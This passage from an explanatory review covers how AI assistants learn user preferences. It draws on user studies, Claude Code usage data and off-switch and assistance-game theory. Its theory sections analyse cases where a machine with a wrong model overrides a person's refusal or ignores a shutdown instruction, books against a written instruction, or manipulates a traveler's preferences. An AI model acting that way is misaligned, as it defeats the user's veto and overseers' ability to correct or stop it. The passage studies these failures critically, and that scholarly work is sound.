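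People who answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also reported less need to double-check its answers, although their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They spent less time reviewing correct answers too, so overlooking errors was not the only reason their reviews were shorter.

The questions made people more willing to accept both correct and faulty answers, but no worse at telling them apart. People accepted correct answers 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones without questions, and 24 points more often with them. Whether the greater willingness to accept answers is harmful depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes and how serious those mistakes are. If 10 of every 100 answers were faulty and these acceptance rates held, the questions would lead people to accept about five faulty answers instead of four, and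 to ask for changes to about 22 correct ones instead of 35. That might be worthwhile when a mistake means a lock arrives a few days late, but it might not be for a medical decision.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of receiving a more suitable answer. When the assistant had not asked about a preference, the answer followed one of two options at random. A participant with a preference on all three decisions therefore had a one-in-eight chance of a full match without questions and a one-in-two chance after two questions. Participants who got a better match had less reason to request changes.

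This may explain part of the increase in accepted faults, because someone who rejected a faulty answer may have been objecting to a different paragraph that did not suit them. Zheng and colleagues also recorded whether people left the faulty paragraph itself unchanged. The difference between the groups on this measure, 66 against 57 percent, could be due to chance, as could the difference in how often people named the fault. To isolate the effect of the questions, a study could give some participants a matched answer without asking them anything, for instance by using preferences they had stated weeks earlier.

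As further evidence, people who had answered questions accepted the model's answer unchanged more often when the fault was in a decision they had been asked about (60 percent) than when it was in the other decision (43 percent). They named the fault in 23 percent of cases when they had been asked about the decision and 37 percent when they had not. Every answer in this group contained exactly one paragraph written without knowing the participant's preference, so a larger number of unsuitable paragraphs cannot explain the gap. But participants may have read an unsuitable paragraph more closely, which would have made a fault in it easier to find.

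Another explanation, from Zheng and colleagues, is that people regard a topic as settled once the assistant has asked about it and visibly used their reply. A traveler who has just chosen an aisle seat may look for "aisle" in the booking and not notice that the date is wrong. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants should more carefully check the parts of an answer that draw on users' replies, since users may check them less.

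These findings cover only faults that people could find on the screen. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement, but only one noticed a factual error that required checking a source. People might check more carefully when making their own decisions, because here the researchers set the requirements and a late lock had no consequences for the participants.

### How deployed assistants ask

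People do not always welcome questions. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), American participants read requests to a chatbot and compared a direct answer with two questions written by GPT-5.5. They most often preferred the direct answer and judged it more natural. They were most open to questions when the user wanted advice, faced a dilemma or was doing creative work or research. But participants saw only the question, without the better answer it might have led to, so the test measured the annoyance of being asked but not the benefit.

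Companies try to make questions quick to answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, could originally ask questions only in plain text. *Seeing like an agent* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that answering them seemed to take unnecessarily long. The developers tried attaching questions to the assistant's plan, which confused the model. They then asked the model to write questions in a special text format, which it did not follow reliably. They settled on a separate multiple-choice tool that pauses the work until the user responds.

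According to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, each use of this tool can include one to four questions with two to four options each. The assistant asks especially often in plan mode, where it examines the existing code and proposes a plan before changing anything. Subagents, which handle parts of a task for a main agent, cannot use the tool, so when an instruction is unclear they have to guess or leave the matter to the main agent.

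Developers who build the tool into their own applications can add an "Other" field for users to type in. This preserves the main benefit of an open question, which is that users can give answers the model didn't list. Without the field, users can choose the option they prefer but can't indicate that all of the options are wrong.

Claude Code also asks for permission before some actions, such as deleting a file. An application can let the user approve a single action or all similar actions in future, and the second choice saves a rule for later sessions. The rule records when the user wants the assistant to ask, though it may reflect only that the user was tired of being interrupted.

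OpenAI's deep research searches the web and writes reports, and whether it asks the user questions first depends on the product. According to OpenAI, the ChatGPT version may ask clarifying questions, and it presents a research plan that the user can edit before the work begins. Users can also interrupt the research to adjust its focus (OpenAI, *Deep research in ChatGPT*). The version for software developers starts work on the request it receives without asking any questions (OpenAI, *Deep research*). Developers who want questions have to add that step themselves, for example with a smaller, faster model.

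Showing users a plan they can edit is also a way to elicit their preferences. A user who sees that a report on electric cars will cover only new models can add used ones, even if the assistant would not have asked about them. But people find it easier to correct what is in a plan than to notice what is missing.

### What usage data can show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why Claude Code stopped working and turned to the user, based on a sample of 500,000 completed turns. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted by the user. Claude itself classified the reasons.

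| Reason for stopping | Share | What the user's reply provides |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | A preference |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Facts |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | What the user meant |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | Access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission |

About half of these stops were therefore attempts to learn what the user wanted. Another third were requests for facts or access, which no model of the user's preferences could have supplied.

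Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked in 16.4 percent of turns and users interrupted in 7.1 percent. One would expect an assistant that can tell when it is uncertain to ask more on harder tasks. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the rates. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026 and mostly concern programming, so they may not apply to newer models or to other uses, such as a travel assistant.

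Data on who makes decisions are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. Users may prefer to leave the details to Claude, or they may not know there was a choice they could object to, such as which of two databases to use.

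Anthropic acknowledges that it could not ask these users whether they got what they wanted. It instead measured success from the transcripts, using evidence such as passing tests, saved code and explicit approval from the user. Passing tests show that a program works as specified, but the user might still have preferred one they never saw.

Zheng and colleagues found that after two questions, people requested fewer changes to suit their preferences, which suggests that the questions had worked. But people also accepted more faulty answers, which is a reason to be cautious about approval too. A company that counted only accepted answers and requests for changes would record both results as improvements.

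A company could learn more by randomly selecting some tasks, producing one result without the questions and another with them, and later asking users to choose between the two without knowing which was which, much as Johnston and colleagues did in their Covid trial. For an expensive or lasting decision, the company could ask again after the user had lived with the result for a few weeks.

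## How a system should act on preferences it cannot fully learn

An assistant usually has to act before it knows everything its user wants. Some researchers think it should stay uncertain and let the user overrule it. Others think it should follow norms suited to its job instead of aiming to satisfy preferences. Still others worry most about how the assistant changes what people want.

### Staying uncertain and asking

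An assistance game models a person and a machine that share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, which the machine cannot see. In the version that *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes, the machine starts out uncertain about those preferences, and human behavior is its ultimate source of information about them, so it has a reason to observe, ask and accept correction. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), AssistanceZero was the first method to solve such games at scale. It helped effectively in the building game Minecraft, where the player could have any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals.

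*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a very small assistance game. The machine can carry out an action, propose it and wait for approval, or do nothing. Refusing a proposal amounts to switching the machine off, so the game also shows when a machine would let people stop it.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob treats the hotel's value to her as equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, where 0 is the value of no booking. If Rob books without asking, the expected value is 10. If Rob asks, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 to her on average, so the expected value is 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking adds 8 because it avoids the 40 percent of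 cases in which the booking would be worth −20 to her on average.

For an action of unknown value U, the gain from asking is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The value of information also applies to a question that lets the person veto an action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this value is never negative if the person vetoes exactly the actions that would harm them, and that it is positive if the machine also assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

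The gain from asking can also be tiny. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel is equally likely to be worth anything between −10 and 90 to Alice, so he is 90 percent sure that she would like it. Booking at once yields 40 on average, and asking first yields 40.5. If the interruption lowers Alice's payoff by even 1, Rob should book without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) notes that the main results of the original game hold only if human feedback is free.

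Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine does the most good when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so a designer cannot solve this problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty makes it defer more but help less, and the loss grows with the number of options. An assistant that rated all twenty flights equally likely to suit the traveler would accept a veto but have no basis for choosing which flight to propose.

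### When a wrong model removes the reason to defer

Rob also has to learn Alice's real wishes from her answer, but Neth points out that a noisy line might turn a "yes" into a "no" or the reverse. The table shows what happens if Rob thinks there is a 5 percent chance of this.

| Rob's belief about the hotel's value | Book without asking | Ask and obey, no errors | Ask and obey, 5% misheard | Value of booking after hearing "no" |
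|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 16.7 | −16.3 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |

When Rob is 90 percent sure that Alice would like the hotel and thinks that more than about 1.2 percent of answers are wrong, the best decision is to book it even after hearing her refuse. Obeying a real refusal would save her only 5 on average, while obeying an approval misheard as a refusal would lose her 45. By Rob's own calculation, free questions still do no harm because Rob can ignore the answers, but Rob no longer has a reason to obey them.

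A mistake in either part of Rob's model could lead it to wrongly override Alice's refusal. If the hotel's value actually ranges from −40 to 60, Rob has the wrong prior and overrides a refusal that it should respect. If Rob hears Alice perfectly but assumes a 5 percent error rate, it has the wrong response model and makes the same mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car would be right to ignore the toddler, because only the car knows what it should do. But an overconfident assistant would reason the same way, so the calculation alone cannot show whether a machine is justified in overriding a person.

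Neth also questions whether asking would always benefit a machine by the machine's own standards. A machine designed to give extra weight to the worst case may avoid a question, even when asking takes no time or effort, because the answer could mislead it. And since exact probability calculations are infeasible for large problems, a machine cannot be certain that it will use an answer correctly.

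A model can also be wrong because it leaves out something the person cares about. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied robots that infer preferences from a person's orders and then do what seems best. With a correct model, the ideal robot of this kind does at least as well as one that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. Their simulated robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were actually best.

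The advantage can disappear when the model lacks an attribute. Suppose the traveler who avoids transit visas orders a flight that is both slower and more expensive than another. If the assistant considers only price and speed, no positive weights make that flight the best, so it overrides the order. Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked attributes obeyed less than they should, while robots whose models had extra, irrelevant ones obeyed more. They therefore recommend richer models. They also suggest checking whether the robot would obey the first order. A robot that picks the weights under which the orders so far are most likely should nearly always do so, and if it would not, its model is probably missing something.

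Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a simple programming error. A machine chooses between an option worth 1 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, who knows which it is. In 10 percent of games, a wrong sign makes the machine count the −50 as +54, so it takes the gamble whatever the person says. The person therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no game can be worth more than 2, the average result is negative. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores that too.

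If the machine must instead obey the shutdown instruction whatever it has learned, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. This protection fails if the machine can bypass the point where the instruction applies. Carey concludes that safety should rest on a small part that people can verify, not on an entire model of human preferences. For a travel assistant, that part could be a spending limit enforced by the bank.

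Sometimes deferring is not the best policy even for a correct machine. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a user wants to delete some files and knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, while the assistant knows which system its code fits.

| User's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks for permission without describing the code, the user should approve only on the new system, which gives an average value of 1. If the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average is 1.75. Telling the user which system the code fits would raise the average to 2 and leave every decision to the user. Asking for approval is therefore much more useful when the assistant also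 shares what it knows. But Garber and colleagues prove that the best policy can defer to the user less when limited communication is allowed than when none is.

### Following the norms of a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target. A preference ranks two options but leaves out the reasons, which usually involve concepts such as health, honesty or beauty that both describe and evaluate. For example, two travelers may both take the train instead of flying, one to reduce emissions and the other because they are afraid of flying. If the only alternative to the plane is a ferry that pollutes more than the plane, the frightened traveler will take it and the other may not. An assistant that recorded only their earlier choices could not predict this difference.

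Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a utility function cannot represent incomparable options. They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. If this person finds neither option better, a system that calculates which is better adds a judgment the person did not make.

They accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as travel planning, where people are usually willing to trade time against comfort. Their objection matters more for an assistant that advises someone for years about work, money and family.

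Their alternative is to have each system follow norms suited to its role. They argue that developers already do this to some extent, because the people who compare chatbot answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful, not whether they would want it themselves. A general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, which would not presume to know what the user wants. When options are hard to compare, it would help the user understand them without declaring one the best. It would respect the user's values, which may outweigh a passing request, and it would refuse to harm other people.

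Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up their answers leaves out the copyright holders, who might deserve a veto.

One objection is that someone has to elicit the norms too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that society must decide what makes a good assistant, and that the assistant must still learn each user's preferences. When there is no agreement on norms, they suggest using the ones people would agree to if they negotiated. But predicting that agreement requires knowing what each side wants.

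In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) adds that asking people about norms places a burden on them. Li cites a study in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed different rules from those developers had written. Involving such groups makes the norms more representative, but the groups must do the work of formulating their values, and the result may depend on whether they have the means to organize that discussion. This could worsen existing inequalities.

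People's answers about norms may also be as unreliable as their answers about flights. Many participants in the axiom experiments accepted absurd rules for their own choices, and they could just as easily accept a bad rule for an assistant. Still, a developer can elicit the norms for a role once instead of separately for every user, and people can read and dispute a written norm more easily than a weight inside a model. Vagueness is the harder problem, because a norm such as "Respect the user's values" does not settle whether a traveler's thrift is a deeply held value or a reaction to last month's bills.

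### When the system changes what people want

Standard assistance games treat the person's preferences as fixed. If preferences can change, a system rewarded for satisfying them can also raise its score by making them easier to satisfy. Neth notes that Rob might have an incentive to change Alice's preferences in this way, and that an off switch would not remove this incentive. Once her preferences have changed, she may see no reason to use the switch.

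Suppose a traveler dislikes overnight flights, which are cheap and easy to find. An assistant can search for good daytime flights, or it can keep showing overnight ones until the traveler stops minding.

| What the assistant does | Value by the traveler's original preferences | Value by the traveler's later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Finds daytime flights | 6 | 6 |
| Wears down the dislike and books overnight flights | 2 | 9 |

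A system rewarded for the traveler's satisfaction at the end of the year gains 3 by changing the traveler's preferences, but the traveler loses 4 as measured by the original preferences. Neither measure is clearly right, since some travelers would be glad to have grown used to cheap flights.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) summarize work by Micah Carroll and colleagues showing that common training methods already favor one measure or another. Learning from demonstrations favors a person's early preferences, training on people's ratings favors the preferences they have after the interaction, and maximizing engagement favors their preferences in the moment. Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule under which a system's behavior must be at least as good as doing nothing by every possible set of preferences. This rules out the manipulation in the table if doing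 nothing is worth more than 2 by the original preferences. But doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and Kanwal and Tran think the rule would often lead a system to do nothing.

Questions can have this effect too. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Adaptive methods favor close choices, so they tend to ask about weak or uncertain preferences.

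### What would make a change legitimate

A traveler may come to prefer night trains after trying one and loving it, or because an assistant hid the daytime trains for a year. Few people would consider the two changes equally acceptable. Franklin and colleagues call people's wishes about how their preferences change "preference-change preferences". They collect several signs of manipulation from other writers. The person may be unaware of the influence and so unable to understand where the new preference came from. The influence may bypass their ability to reflect, make a good option needlessly slow and complicated, or serve the designer's interests at the person's expense.

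Kanwal and Tran want to govern how a system influences preferences, since they think it cannot avoid influencing them. They propose five constraints.

| Constraint | What it requires | How a travel assistant could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system doesn't create lasting conflict between a person's wants, goals and values | Pushing upgrades on someone who is saving for a house |
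| Reflective endorsement | The person approves of the outcome when looking back | Booking trips that the traveler regrets |
| Bounded influence | Preferences don't move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have been | Showing only overnight flights until the dislike fades |
| Epistemic integrity | The system doesn't worsen factual errors that affect preferences | Letting the traveler think that the daytime flights are full |
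| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less the system knows, the more it keeps the person's options open | Buying a nonrefundable ticket on a guess |

Reflective endorsement has a serious weakness. It relies on the person's preferences at the end, so a system that manipulates someone successfully can also win their approval. Bounded influence might catch this, by comparing the person's preferences with those they would have had under some baseline. In symbols, with θ for the person's expected preferences at each time t, the total change must stay within a budget B:

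Σ_t distance(θ_t with the system, θ_t under the baseline) ≤ B

Kanwal and Tran leave others to choose the distance, the budget and the baseline. The baseline could be a traveler with no assistant, or one with a good human travel agent. They also acknowledge that limiting change is the wrong aim when someone's current preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because changing those preferences may restore the person's control.

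A stricter test would require that the person knew about the influence while it was happening, could have stopped it, formed no false beliefs because of it, and still approves after learning exactly how it worked. The night train passes this test, but the hidden daytime trains fail it, however happy the traveler is now. The test is less useful for changes that nobody planned. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences also drift, and that people deliberately change them, for instance by practicing an art to appreciate it. The new preference is no better informed than the old one, so choosing between them requires a further normative assumption.

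### One traveler with two answers

The traveler in the earlier example chose an overnight flight in March and wrote in April that they never fly overnight. In June, the assistant finds an overnight flight that is much cheaper than the daytime one. The overnight flight would be better than the daytime one by 3 if the traveler still accepts such flights and worse by 6 if not.

An assistant that considers the two cases equally likely expects the overnight flight to be worse by 1.5, so without asking it would book the daytime flight. Asking would raise the expected value by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A second assistant, which trusts behavior more than words, puts the chance that the traveler accepts overnight flights at 90 percent. It expects the overnight flight to be better by 2.1, and asking would add only 0.6. If the inconvenience of a question counts as 1, the first assistant asks, while the second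 books an overnight flight without asking, against a written instruction.

| | Stays uncertain and defers | Follows norms for a travel assistant | Limits its influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asks | Whether an overnight flight is acceptable, if the answer is worth the interruption | Which of the two statements it should follow | What changed after March, in neutral wording |
| What it does | Proposes the flight with the highest expected value | Books nothing that contradicts a written instruction without confirmation | Shows both flights equally prominently and keeps the booking changeable |
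| What it leaves to the user | A veto | The trade-off between money and sleep | Whether the April rule should last |
| How it can go wrong | A wrong prior makes it skip the question or ignore the answer | The norm may favor whoever wrote it, such as an employer who wants low fares | Its questions may become a burden and an influence themselves |

Only the assistant that limits its influence has a specific reason to check how it influenced the March choice. If it had listed the overnight flight first and put the daytime flights on a second page, that choice would be weak evidence of what the traveler wanted. An assistant that merely stays uncertain could also discount the choice, but only if its response model included the effect of listing order.

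The approaches can also be combined. A norm that the assistant must confirm before contradicting a written instruction protects the traveler when the assistant's prior is wrong. The assistant can still use the value of information to decide what else to ask, and limits on its influence would stop it from settling the conflict by pressing the traveler until they give in.

They disagree most when the traveler doesn't reply before the fare expires. The assistant that relies on behavior buys the overnight ticket, while the one that follows the norm books the daytime flight. Following the norm leaves the traveler 3 worse off if they would have accepted the overnight flight and 6 better off if they would not, so it does better on average unless the chance of acceptance is above two thirds. An assistant that cannot reliably estimate that chance has a good reason to follow the written instruction.
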